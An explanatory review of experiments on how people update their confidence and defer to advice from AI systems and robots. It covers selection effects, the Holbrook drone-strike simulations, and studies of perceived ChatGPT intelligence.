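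The second comparison has a selection problem. After agreement, nearly everyone keeps their answer, so the average covers confident and unsure participants alike. After disagreement, many unsure participants switch, so those who keep their answer tend to have been more confident from the start. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people were less likely to respond to advice when they were more confident to begin with. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, that people with stronger initial beliefs switched less often.

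Selection alone can make an unbiased group look biased. Suppose that half of all initial decisions have a confidence of 0.60 and half 0.95, and that everyone puts the machine's accuracy at 0.80. After agreement, the less confident half gain 26 points and the more confident half gain 4, an average of about 15. After disagreement, the less confident half switch, while the more confident half keep their decisions and lose 12 points. The average gain looks larger than the loss, although everyone followed the rule exactly. Within the more confident half, disagreement changed confidence about three times as much as agreement did.

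Differences in how people see the machine can produce a larger gap. Suppose everyone starts with a confidence of 0.70, but half think the machine is right 60% of the time and the other half think it is right 90% of the time.

| Believed accuracy | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | rises to 0.778 | stays with the first answer at 0.609 |
| 0.90 | rises to 0.955 | switches, at 0.794 in the new answer |

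Confidence rises by an average of 17 points when the machine agrees, and falls by an average of 9 points among people who keep their first answer when it disagrees. The second average leaves out the people who would have lost the most confidence in their first answer, because they abandoned it.

Röthlingshöfer's team stress that each participant experienced both agreement and disagreement, so stable differences between people can't explain the gap. But selection can also occur within a participant, who may be sure of one diagnosis and unsure of the next, and will tend to keep the first when contradicted and change the second. The team also point out that decisions took about 1.8 times as long after contradiction, but a different answer gives people something to think about whether or not they are biased.

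None of this rules out confirmation bias. The best evidence for it that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite is an experiment with human partners, in which people took account of how strongly a partner agreed but not how strongly a partner disagreed. Selection doesn't easily explain that result. For the AI studies, a fairer test would compare trials that began at the same confidence and include the people who switched. Röthlingshöfer's team have published their trial-level data, so other researchers could do at least the first part.

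### Putting everyone on one scale

To include people who switch answers, researchers need to measure confidence in the same answer throughout. Someone who goes from 65% sure of option A to 63% sure of option B has moved 28 points, since their confidence in A has fallen to 37%.

Wu's team asked 304 participants to judge factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI-written response, then use the slider again. People who thought the AI disagreed with them moved about 25 points further towards its position than people who thought it agreed.

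This is what the rule predicts and the opposite of what the average ratings in the self-diagnosis study suggest. Part of the difference reflects the limits of the slider, since a person at 80 can move only 20 points one way but 80 the other. The AI was also always right about the factual claims and gave sources, so many people who switched had good reason to. Still, the effect of disagreement doesn't look weak when the measure includes everyone.

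Wu's team also checked whether participants knew what the AI had said, which most studies take for granted. After each response, participants indicated which side they thought the AI took, and they were wrong 9.8% of the time. Misreading the AI's position reverses the change in confidence, so someone who mistakes disagreement for agreement will become more confident when they should have become less so.

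These mistakes explain some of the cases in which people moved away from the AI's position. Participants moved away from its actual position in 19.3% of trials, but from the position they thought it had taken in only 12.2%. When they had misread the AI, they moved away from its actual position in 75% of trials, compared with 13% of the others. Chatbots' paragraph-length answers are easier to misread than one-word labels, so studies of chatbots may underestimate how strongly people respond to what they believe the machine said.

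That still leaves about one trial in eight in which people moved away from the position they understood the AI to take. Under the rule, this makes sense only if they thought the AI was wrong more often than right, or if they took a weak argument as a sign that there was no better one. People moved away from the AI's actual position more often after hedged responses (22.7%) than after neutral ones (17.6%), which fits the second explanation.

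A confident tone also had a limited effect. On average, people moved 10.6 points towards hedged responses, 15.6 towards neutral ones and 13.2 towards emphatic ones. If readers had taken tone at face value, the emphatic responses should have moved them furthest. Some may have suspected overstatement and expected the emphatic responses to be less accurate.

### Surest when rejecting wrong advice

In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants saw the system's prediction only when it contradicted their own answer, and they switched in 43.58% of these cases. They accepted about 59% of correct predictions but only 16% of wrong ones. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly higher than the 92.5% they would have reached by always following the system.

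Participants rated their confidence after the second decision. They were most confident when they had rejected a wrong prediction. When they had accepted a correct one, they were no more confident than when they had made a mistake.

This was the wrong way round in one respect, because the shares that Kokje's team report imply that participants were right in about 87% of the cases where they switched and only about 54% of those where they held out. Switching should usually have left them fairly confident. If both knew the system's true accuracy, a holdout would need a starting confidence of about 0.99 for the rule to make them as sure as a switcher who started at 0.60.

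But they didn't know it, because Kokje's team had told them only that the system could be wrong and gave no outcome feedback. The design also made the system look worse than it was. It was wrong in 7.5% of all its predictions but in about 36% of those that participants saw, because they weren't shown its correct predictions when they agreed with it. Selection probably also contributed. People reject wrong advice most easily when the two faces are plainly alike or plainly different, and they are likely to feel sure about such pairs anyway.

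Kokje's team found that people can follow a machine without much confidence in its answer. The team did not record confidence in the first decision, so the results can't show how much anyone's confidence changed.

### Deciding whether to use the advice at all

Vodrahalli and colleagues propose a different account, the activation-integration model, in which people first decide whether to use the advice (activation) and then how far to move their confidence (integration). On this view, a better opinion of the machine makes people more likely to use its advice but doesn't affect how far they move their confidence when they do.

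The Bayesian rule and the two-stage model can produce the same averages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who think little of a machine move 8 points towards its advice on average, and people who think highly of it move 12. Under the Bayesian rule, if everyone in a group has the same beliefs and starting confidence, each person moves by the group's average. Under the two-stage model, 40% of the first group and 60% of the second might each move 20 points while the others ignore the advice. Researchers can distinguish the two accounts only by looking at the spread of individual responses.

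Roughly half to two thirds of the responses in Vodrahalli's experiments barely moved or did not move at all. In Wu's experiment, 22.1% of responses stayed exactly the same, most of the others moved by up to 25 points, and a small separate cluster moved by about 50. Under the rule, anyone who thinks the machine is better than chance should move at least a little, so large numbers of unchanged answers favour the two-stage model. However, some people may not have bothered to move the slider for a small change, or may have already reached the end of it.

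The evidence on belief is less clear. Vodrahalli's participants were more likely to use advice when they had more faith in its source. Each additional standard deviation of faith (a typical difference between participants) raised the odds by about 28%, while each additional standard deviation of initial confidence cut them by about 44%. The coefficient for how far people moved was 0.001, practically zero.

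That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers measured movement as the change in certainty about the person's original answer. If a better opinion of the machine makes certainty rise more after agreement and fall more after disagreement, the two effects offset each other in a single average. The statistical model had no term to let the effect of that opinion differ between the two cases, so a coefficient near zero is also compatible with the Bayesian rule.

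A second comparison avoids this problem. Labeling the advice as AI or human affected how many responses changed, but among those that did change, the weight of advice was similar under both labels. This supports the two-stage model more directly, though it compares labels rather than individual beliefs.

The link between beliefs about AI and use of its advice was similar in Britain. It was weaker and inconclusive in Asia, and it disappeared among 37 dermatologists who judged whether to biopsy a skin lesion, perhaps because the group was small. When the researchers told different groups that the advice was right 65%, 80% or 95% of the time, the link was clearly positive only in the 80% group. People may rely less on their general beliefs about AI when they are told how accurate the advice is.

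A mixture of the two accounts seems most plausible. People probably ignore a good deal of advice, especially when they feel sure, and respond to the rest in a graded way. If a machine's perceived intelligence mainly affects whether people listen to it, two people who have both decided to listen may be equally swayed, even if one thinks far more highly of the machine.

### When initial confidence follows the machine

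Both accounts treat initial confidence as something the person brings to the task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that it can change with exposure to a machine. Their 270 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, judging 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI system that displayed its confidence, then another 40 alone. The system was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%. Participants were right about 64% of the time without help.

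In the second stage, participants' confidence in their own first answers moved closer to the system's average confidence, although they gave these answers before seeing its prediction. People who were less confident than the system tended to become more confident, and some who were more confident became less so. Part of the change remained in the third stage, when the system was no longer present. It happened even among participants who only watched the system make decisions.

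Participants became more confident without becoming more accurate. In the first stage, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but by the second stage this correlation had almost disappeared. About three quarters of participants were overconfident but still less confident than the system, so moving towards the system's confidence made their own less accurate. The study had no comparison group that never saw the AI, so some of the change in confidence could have come from practice or familiarity with the task.

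Participants who received outcome feedback shifted their confidence less towards the system's, and in the third stage the gap between the two was no longer reliably different from the initial gap. Feedback gave them a record of their own performance to compare with the confidence the system displayed.

Where the system acted as an adviser, participants also gave a final answer after seeing its prediction. Their average confidence differed from the system's by 7.9 points in their first answers and by 3.0 in their final answers. People could have copied the system's confidence or reasoned well, and we can't distinguish the two from an average that combines cases of agreement and switching. An ideal reasoner who always followed a machine with 80% accuracy would also be 80% confident on average, as in the opening example, with higher confidence after agreement and lower confidence after switching.

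The change in first answers is harder to defend, because the rule compares *p* with *q* and the machine's displayed confidence raised *p* for most people without making them better at the task. Higher confidence makes people less willing to switch. Among participants advised by the system, those whose confidence matched their accuracy less well more often kept a wrong answer when the system was right. Li and colleagues attribute this to participants' confidence having risen towards the machine's. A machine that displays high confidence may therefore make people more likely to reject its advice, even when the advice is right.

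## The drone-strike simulations that tested perceived intelligence

In 2024, Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments in which a robot gave people advice. The experiments bear on all three predictions of the rule for an ideal reasoner. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance.

The team wanted to study high-stakes decisions in which people can't check the adviser in time, such as medics deciding which casualties to treat first. Psychologists call this uncertainty ambiguity. It differs from ordinary risk, where the odds are known, because people lack the information to work them out.

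### One trial

Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The experimenters asked them to take the simulation as seriously as they could. The participants' task was to kill violent enemies without harming civilian allies. Withdrawing every time would not protect civilians, because any enemies spared would go on to kill them.

Each of the 12 trials began with eight grey aerial photographs of buildings, shown for 650 milliseconds each with no pause between them, for a total of 5.2 seconds. Four had a checkmark for enemies, and four had a tilde (~) for allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and participants could look at it for as long as they needed to remember which symbol it had.

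Participants chose "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). The robot then gave its opinion, agreeing in half of the trials and disagreeing in the rest, whether or not the participant was right. Participants chose again and rated their confidence a second time. Finally, the robot repeated its opinion, and participants decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. They never found out whether they had been right.

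When it introduced itself, the robot had said that it could process this kind of image but could make mistakes, and that the final decisions were up to the participant. In the laboratory it turned towards the photographs as they appeared, although it had no software for processing them. It also agreed with each participant's answer in a practice trial.

### The participants and the robots

The first experiment involved 135 students, with an average age of 21, in a laboratory at the University of California, Merced. For 66 of them, the adviser was a physical robot 1.75 metres tall, with a moving torso and arms and a projected face. The other 69 saw the same robot as a life-size projection. Both versions spoke, gestured and reacted to the students' choices with remarks such as "I don't agree" or "I think that's the right choice".

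The second experiment took place online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42. One group of 146 people interacted with the humanoid from the projection. Another 139 interacted with a box-like machine that had cameras and spoke the same lines. The remaining 138 had the same machine, but after explaining the task aloud, it only displayed "enemy" or "ally" in a text box.

### How often people switched

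| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Initial decisions that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their decision after agreement | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed it after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Fired or withdrew contrary to their initial decision, after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People reversed most of the decisions that the robot disputed and almost none of those it supported. UC Merced's announcement of the results, *Study* (2024), describes this as about two-thirds of people letting a robot change their minds. However, the percentages are shares of decisions rather than of people. Each participant faced six disagreements, and the average online participant gave way in about four, though some may have given way every time and others never.

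The robot repeated its view before people decided whether to fire or withdraw, which gave it a second chance to persuade those who had not accepted it. This made little difference. In the laboratory, slightly more people acted on the robot's view than had accepted it in their second answer, while online slightly fewer did.

In both experiments, participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse, and the odds of a reversal were about 1.6 times as high when the initial decision was "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist unreliable advice to harm someone more than unreliable advice to hold back. The rule for an ideal reasoner can't explain this difference, because it covers only the chance of being right. Participants seem to have let the consequences of a mistake influence what they said they had seen.

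### What switching did to accuracy

A robot that agrees at random with half of all answers is right half the time overall, but less often when it disagrees. When there are two options, a robot that disagrees is right only if the participant was wrong, which happened in about 28% of disagreements in the laboratory and about 35% online. A participant who switched after every disagreement would therefore have got most of those trials wrong.

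In the trials where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18.3 percentage points in the laboratory and 23.7 online. The university's announcement reports a fall from about 70% to about 50% without saying that the figures apply only to these trials. In the other half of the trials, the robot agreed and people hardly changed their answers, so the loss over all 12 trials was roughly half as large, about 9 points in the laboratory and 12 online.

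According to the statistical models in both experiments, participants were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one, so they didn't follow the robot blindly. If the initial decisions that the robot disagreed with in the laboratory were as accurate as initial decisions there overall, the published percentages imply that people reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones.

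The same calculation doesn't work for the online experiment. It implies that people reversed 70% of their right answers and 62% of their wrong ones, which contradicts the model, in which they reversed right answers less often. If the model is correct, at least 44.8% of their answers should have been right after disagreement, but the paper reports 41.3%. Either their initial decisions were unusually accurate on the trials where the robot disagreed, or one of the published figures is wrong. A safer estimate is that online accuracy fell by at most 20 percentage points on those trials and 10 across all trials.

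### What happened to confidence

Average initial confidence was about 55 out of 100 in the laboratory and 56 online. These ratings are not probabilities, because 0 meant "not at all" confident and no fixed rating corresponded to a 50% chance of being right. The direction of the changes can still be compared with the rule.

| Situation | Laboratory, before | Laboratory, shift | Online, before | Online, shift |
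|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot disagreed, participant kept the decision | 65.96 | −9.48 | 66.98 | −8.35 |
| Robot disagreed, participant switched | 48.86 | −0.47 | 50.03 | +3.96 |

When the robot agreed and participants kept their decision, their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments. The robot's agreement was random, so they had learned nothing from it, and their answers were no more accurate than before.

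People who switched to the robot's answer remained quite unsure, ending up about as confident as they had started, as in the self-diagnosis and skin-lesion studies. Those who held out had started about 17 points more confident than those who switched, which shows how large the selection problem among holdouts can be.

### Perceived intelligence and the three predictions

Participants rated the robot on the Godspeed scale for perceived intelligence only after the last trial, so it is unclear whether perceived intelligence influenced their decisions or the reverse. Although the robots' advice was random, their average scores in the five groups ranged from 3.86 to 4.17 out of 5.

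People who gave the robot higher ratings reversed their decisions more often. When the robot disagreed, a rating one standard deviation higher (about 0.7 points on the five-point scale) was associated with odds of reversal about 1.7 times as high in the laboratory and 1.9 times as high online. For example, if a laboratory participant who gave an average rating reversed 58% of disputed decisions, someone whose rating was one standard deviation higher would reverse about 71%, and someone whose rating was one standard deviation lower would reverse about 45%.

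In both experiments, Holbrook and colleagues also found the statistically significant interaction that indicates moderation, with coefficients of 1.08 in the laboratory and 0.39 online. The difference between the coefficients probably means little. People reversed a decision after agreement only about 10 times in the laboratory and 56 times online, so a few more or fewer reversals could have changed the coefficients substantially. The link within the disagreement trials is based on far more reversals and was similar in both experiments.

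The results for confidence were less consistent. Each coefficient in the table is how much the confidence shift differs, in standard deviations, when the rating is one standard deviation higher. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if no link existed, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

| Prediction for people who find the robot more intelligent | Laboratory | Online |
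|---|---|---|
| They gain more confidence when it agrees | Supported (0.14) | Supported (0.09) |
| They lose more when they keep their decision despite disagreement | Supported (−0.14) | No reliable link (*p* = 0.158) |
| Their confidence rises more when they switch | No reliable link (*p* = 0.145) | Supported (0.07) |

The effects were modest. The confidence shift probably had a standard deviation of about 26 points, judging by how the models' coefficients compare with the raw averages. If so, someone whose rating was one standard deviation above average gained about 20 points from agreement in the laboratory and 18 online, where the average participant gained 16.

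Selection may explain why only the first prediction held in both experiments, since it hardly affects the trials where the robot agreed. After disagreement, people who think highly of the robot will keep their answer only when they are very sure, and under the rule, people who start near certainty lose fewer points. Someone who thinks more of the robot can therefore lose less confidence while still following the rule. For example, a person who starts at 0.97 and believes the robot is right 80% of the time should lose 8 points, while a person who starts at 0.65 and believes it is right 60% of the time should lose 10.

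A similar problem affects people who switch. Those who think highly of the robot will give up even answers they were fairly sure of, so their confidence has less room to rise. The laboratory experiment may also have missed a small effect more easily, because it had only about 470 switches after disagreement, against about 1,700 online. But the number of cases can't explain the lack of a link among the online holdouts, who provided more than twice as many cases as those in the laboratory.

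### Two puzzling minus signs

Holbrook and colleagues say they coded a reversal as 1 and a repeated decision as 0, so a positive coefficient should mean that higher ratings went with more reversals. The coefficients for the disagreement trials are negative (−0.55 in the laboratory and −0.63 online), yet they interpret both as showing more reversals.

The other published coefficients suggest that the text is right and that the models predicted repeated decisions. Taken literally, the laboratory model implies that, with the projected robot as adviser, a typical participant who had correctly identified an ally would reverse that decision 21% of the time when the robot agreed and 98% of the time when it disagreed, but the observed averages were 1.2% and 58.3%.

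The coefficients make sense if the software treated repeating the initial decision as the outcome and also swapped the codes of the two-valued predictors, as some statistical programs do by default. They then imply reversal rates of 0.5% to 2% after agreement and 45% to 79% after disagreement, depending on the initial decision and the robot. Each range includes the observed average. Swapping the codes of both the outcome and a predictor doesn't change the sign of the coefficient. The software would not have recoded the intelligence rating, because it is a continuous score, which would explain why only its coefficient has the unexpected sign.

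### Judging the robot at this one task

The Godspeed scale measures a general impression, so in the online experiment the team also had participants rate the robot's ability and their own at this particular task, from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"). On average they gave the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85, although they were right in 65% of their initial decisions and the robot was right half the time.

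People who rated the robot further above themselves reversed more of their decisions when it disagreed. All three predictions about confidence also held with this measure, including the loss of confidence among holdouts, which the general rating had failed to predict online. These results would be expected if the rule is roughly correct, because the narrower question compares the machine with the person, as the rule does, while a general rating of intelligence measures only the machine, and only loosely.

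### A humanlike body made little difference

The physical robot had no more influence than its projection, although participants rated it as slightly more intelligent (4.09 against 3.86). Based on the association between ratings and reversals, a gap of that size would add only four or five percentage points to the reversal rate, which the laboratory experiment was too small to detect.

In the online experiment, participants reversed 67.9% of disputed decisions with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the machine that used a text box. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that humanlike conversation modestly increased trust. They base this on two significant interactions, but these also depend on the rare reversals after agreement. If the coding is as described above, the models' estimates for disagreement alone are not statistically reliable for either of the more talkative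 robots (*p* = 0.331 and 0.244), so the difference of three or four percentage points could easily be chance.

The confidence results only partly matched the team's predictions. People who kept their answer when the machine disagreed lost more confidence with the humanoid (10.64 points) than with the text box (7.07), as predicted. But people who switched gained less with the humanoid (2.58 points) than with the text box (6.75), when the team had expected them to gain more. Disagreement from the humanoid left people about 4 points less confident than disagreement from the text box, whether or not they switched.

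The online experiment was also a weak test of humanlikeness, because participants rated the humanoid only slightly more humanlike than the text-box machine (2.61 versus 2.30 out of 5). People readily expect a box with cameras to recognise images, but the team suggest that a humanlike body may matter more in tasks such as negotiation, where people might expect a robot with a face to understand others better.

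### Competence or authority

People may follow a robot because they think it is right, or because they feel they ought to obey it or don't want to contradict it. Holbrook and colleagues included the intelligence ratings partly to separate these motives. They argue that mere conformity would not depend on how competent people thought the robot was. Since people who rated it as more intelligent switched more often, they infer that trust in its competence was at least part of the reason. After the online experiment, they allow that other motives may also have played a part.

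The ratings alone give this inference limited support. People tend to think authorities are competent, so someone who defers to the robot as an authority could also rate it highly. The robot's ratings for intelligence, likeability and the other Godspeed qualities also rose and fell together, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to perceived intelligence alone.

The robots' remarks may have put social pressure on participants. When participants switched, the talking robots might say "Thank you for changing your mind". When participants withdrew from a target that they and the robot had both identified as an enemy, the robot might ask why.

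The results from the machine with the text box are better evidence for the team's conclusion. It didn't thank anyone or complain during the trials, yet people reversed 65.1% of the decisions it disagreed with, almost as many as with the talking robots. So social pressure from the robot's manner can't account for most of the switching. People also gave way far more readily when they were unsure or wrong, which is easier to explain if they were trying to find the right answer.

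The experimenters' authority is harder to rule out as an explanation, because they introduced every version of the robot as a partner that would help with the task. Participants could reasonably assume that researchers wouldn't give them a useless partner, and therefore that the robot was competent. In this case, deference to authority and trust in competence may be the same thing.

### Beyond students and simulated strikes

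Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. They did not recruit participants for military, police or emergency experience, and they call for studies of people who have it. They also acknowledge that the simulation was not particularly stressful, although participants said they took it seriously. Stress might make people rely on a robot more, because they would have less attention for questioning it.

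Another limit is that participants couldn't look at the symbols again or ask a second adviser, so an unsure person could only guess or follow the robot. Holbrook told UC Merced that the findings could apply to police officers and paramedics and, to some degree, to decisions such as buying a home. The comparison with a paramedic in a hurry is reasonable, but a home buyer usually has weeks to gather other evidence. The experiments provide little evidence about how people use a machine's opinion when they can check it.

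Some research on military decisions has found the opposite. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study that found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept an algorithm's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this reluctance. The results partly agree, since participants in the drone-strike simulations were also more reluctant to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse. People may defer much more readily about what a picture showed than about whether an attack is worth the civilian deaths.

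Comments from participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical military decisions, support the same conclusion. Many doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and one said the system was useful for intelligence but not for advice. No one who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But people who follow a machine may not realise how much it has influenced them, or may prefer to give reasons of their own, so the comments are weaker evidence than a count of reversals.

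Holbrook's laboratory has since simulated more realistic emergencies in virtual reality, including fires with heat, smoke and the smell of burning. According to UC Merced, more than half of the participants in one study delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay, and people were much more willing to follow humanoid robots than the drone-strike results suggest. The university's account doesn't include how many would have delayed without a robot, so the size of the robot's influence is unclear.

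## Whether perceived intelligence causes the deference

In the drone-strike simulations, people who found the robot more intelligent reversed more of the decisions it disputed. It's tempting to conclude that any system would gain influence if it seemed more intelligent. That conclusion depends on an argument with three premises:

1. People differ in how intelligent they find the same system.
2. People who rate a system's intelligence higher defer to it more.
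3. Nothing else explains this link.

If all three are true, making a system seem more intelligent would make people defer to it more.

People differ in how intelligent they think AI systems are. When Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's intelligence from 1 to 100, the average was 59 and the standard deviation 25, so neither 35 nor 85 was an unusual score. Researchers have also found the link between perceived intelligence and deference with different machines and tasks. The claim that nothing else explains this link has weaker support.

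### Other ways to get the same link

Deference may have influenced the ratings of intelligence, rather than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues collected the ratings after the last trial, when participants already knew how often they had given way. Participants who had changed most of their answers to match the robot's had a motive to rate it as intelligent, because a low rating would imply that they had been foolish to defer. Those who had kept their answers had a motive to rate it lower.

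Another explanation is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the rating and the behaviour. Low self-confidence is an obvious candidate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people are unsure of themselves and 100 are sure. The unsure people reverse 80% of disputed decisions and the sure people 40%, whatever they think of the machine. But 70 of the unsure people rate it highly, compared with 30 of the sure people.

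People who rate the machine highly would then reverse 68% of disputed decisions, and the others only 52%. This 16-point gap would exist even though the ratings influenced no one. It would disappear if the comparison were between people who were equally sure of themselves.

The main models in the drone-strike paper don't make this comparison. They adjust for whether the initial decision was right and whether it was "enemy" or "ally", but not for how confident the participant was. Holbrook's team had recorded that confidence, and it was much lower among people who later switched.

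*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provides evidence that self-confidence affects deference. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with outcome feedback, they did ten harder rounds, usually with a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. When the recommendation came from an AI, people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got all five right.

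A practice score measures skill as well as confidence, and skilled people have good reason to switch less. To create the link in the drone-strike data, low self-confidence would have to both make people switch more and raise their opinion of the robot, and the practice score bears only on the first effect.

General experience of AI may affect both how much people trust it and how often they switch their answers after its recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. They estimated that people switched 20% of the time if they had the lowest scores, 25% if they had moderate scores and 16% if they had the highest. People with higher scores also tended to trust AI more. Because switching rises and then falls with experience, a statistical model that assumes a linear effect of experience would miss much of that effect.

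### Advice from "ChatGPT"

The 2025 study by Colombatto's team is the best test so far of the link between ratings and deference, partly because it randomised which came first. The researchers recruited participants in July and August 2024 and matched the sample to the US population by age and gender. They planned for 200 people but expanded the study because their main question, about consciousness, remained unresolved.

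Participants answered 40 questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. Each participant's advice actually came from one of ten people who had answered the same questions in an earlier experiment, so the "AI" was right 62.48% of the time, about as often as the participants (62.70%).

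The advice contradicted participants on 38.57% of trials, and they reversed their answer on 58.30% of those. They had replaced many of their own answers with those of an equally accurate adviser, and their final accuracy, 63.08%, was practically the same as before.

Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental capacities, ten for intelligence and ten for experience, such as happiness and fear. The average rating for experience was only 12.

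People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often (coefficient 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.46). The coefficient appears to be in percentage points, so each extra point of rated intelligence went with about 0.31 percentage points more reversals. Someone whose rating was one standard deviation above average would reverse about 66% of disputed answers, compared with 58% for the average person.

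Colombatto's team call this relationship strong, which describes the evidence for it. Their Bayesian analysis favoured including intelligence in the model by a factor of about 635, but the difference in behaviour was a modest 8 points. Reversal rates had a standard deviation of about 37 points in each half of the task, so most of the variation between people had other sources.

### The opposite link with experience

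People who credited ChatGPT with more feeling took its advice less often. The coefficient of −1.04 (interval −2.04 to −0.04) is not directly comparable with the much smaller one for intelligence, because the model also includes the product of the two ratings. The −1.04 therefore probably applies to people who think ChatGPT has no intelligence at all. For someone whose rating of its intelligence was average, the published coefficients give about −0.45, a rough estimate because of rounding. On that estimate, the links of perceived feeling and perceived intelligence to taking advice are similar in size, measured in standard deviations, and opposite in direction.

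The negative link helps to rule out some confounders. People who rate everything highly and readily press "yes" would produce positive links with both ratings, and so would people who are enthusiastic about AI. Because the two links have opposite signs, neither tendency can easily explain the result for intelligence.

Ratings of consciousness support the same reasoning. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious tended to take its advice slightly less (a correlation of −0.10), but said they trusted it more in general (0.25). A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have suggested that seeing a mind in the machine makes people defer to it, although their choices did not show this.

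Low self-confidence remains a possible explanation, because the study didn't measure how sure participants were of their answers. Someone who knows little geography may both defer to ChatGPT and be impressed by anything that seems to know more. Habit is another possible explanation. People who used digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa more often also took more of the advice, about 3 percentage points more for each step on an eight-step scale of use. The regression that links perceived intelligence to advice-taking doesn't adjust for how often people used these assistants.

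### Whether the link held when ratings came first

Task order was random, with 201 participants rating ChatGPT before they received any of its advice and 209 rating it afterwards. Following the advice can't have affected the first group's ratings, so if the link between perceived intelligence and deference held in that group, reverse causation within the experiment couldn't explain it.

Colombatto's team don't report the link separately for people who rated intelligence before the advice task and those who rated it after. The two groups' average ratings were similar, at 58.46 before the task and 60.28 after. The ratings were also unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, even among people who had already seen it.

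Similar averages are limited evidence that deference didn't affect the ratings, because the average could stay the same if people who had followed the advice raised their rating and people who had resisted it lowered theirs.

But changes of that kind would tend to spread the ratings out, and the published standard deviations, 24.38 after the advice task and 25.63 before it, show no sign of that. If reverse causation produced the whole link, the link would also have to be about twice as strong among the 209 as it was overall, to make up for its absence among the 201. That is possible, but it would normally widen the spread noticeably. Reverse causation most likely explains only part of the result, if any.

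The team have put the anonymised data online, so anyone could check the 201 directly. A positive result would still not rule out confounding. Rating ChatGPT first could also create some of the link, because a person who has just described it as good at reasoning may feel inconsistent if they then ignore it.

### Changing only the label

An experiment can avoid both problems by randomly assigning people different impressions of the same adviser. But it is hard to change how intelligent the adviser seems without also changing other impressions of it. Most researchers have changed something related instead, and the simplest option is to change whether people think the adviser is a machine.

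The clearest example is *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they looked sadder or happier on average. They then saw an answer from either an AI system or a person and could change their own. The researchers described the source of that answer either truthfully or as the opposite. Each of the four combinations had 50 participants. The table shows how often participants changed their answer after a disagreement.

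| Real source of the answer | Described as AI | Described as human |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.72% | 16.84% |
| Human | 31.84% | 11.27% |

Describing the answer as coming from an AI raised switching by about 18 percentage points, averaged over the two actual sources. The actual source made a difference of about 3 points. Participants who saw truthful descriptions and those who saw false ones were recruited in separate rounds, but the description had an effect in both rounds, so differences between the two groups can't easily explain it.

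Participants had little reason to favour this machine. It had learned from human judgements that were slightly biased towards "sad" and had exaggerated that bias, classifying 65% of the arrays as sadder when only half were.

Glickman and Sharot varied machine identity. They introduced the AI as an algorithm trained for the task, which suggests competence, but the published comparison includes no ratings of intelligence. The label might also have worked because people feel less awkward deferring to a machine than to a stranger, or expect a machine to be more consistent.

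The earlier experiments by Vodrahalli's team make perceived competence the more likely reason, because the AI label had more influence only on tasks where most participants expected AI to do well. If participants were generally willing to defer to machines, the label would have had more influence on every task.

Horowitz and Kahn found a similar reversal. People switched more often for the AI than for the human analyst when told that the adviser was still in training, but most often for the human when told that it had been extensively tested. People seem to use the word "AI" as a substitute for information about competence, and the AI's advantage seems to disappear once they have more specific information.

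### A machine partner that lowered people's confidence

Believing that a partner is a machine can also change what people think of themselves. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024), 14 people judged which of two clouds of moving dots was drifting closer to the vertical. They said whether they were sure, then saw a partner's answer and could change their own. The partner was supposedly a person in some blocks of trials and a machine in others. The researchers had invented both partners and programmed them to be equally accurate.

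Participants said they were sure of 63% of their answers in the blocks with a human partner and 59% in the blocks with a machine. They gave these ratings before seeing the partner's answer, and their own accuracy did not differ between the two. Just expecting a machine's answer seems to have made them doubt themselves. In the income-prediction study by Li and colleagues, working with a machine made most people more confident, but that machine displayed high confidence.

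When the partner disagreed, participants switched their answer 54% of the time if the partner was a machine and 35% if it was a person. Switching helped here because both partners were better at the task than the participants were. After seeing the partner's answer, participants were right 87% of the time with the machine and 82% with the person.

Under the rule for an ideal reasoner, people should switch more often if they rate the machine's ability higher or their own lower. An experiment that counts only switches can't distinguish these two causes, which complicates the argument that perceived intelligence causes the deference.

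In this study the loss of confidence was probably a minor factor. Participants switched about 49 percentage points more often when they were unsure than when they were sure. A rise of 4 percentage points in unsure answers should therefore have added about 2 points to the switching rate, but the gap between machine and human was 19 points. The choice between "sure" and "not sure" is crude, though, and may hide further doubt among the answers people called unsure. With only 14 participants, even the drop in "sure" answers from 63% to 59% needs to be replicated in a larger group.

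### Changing what people believe about accuracy

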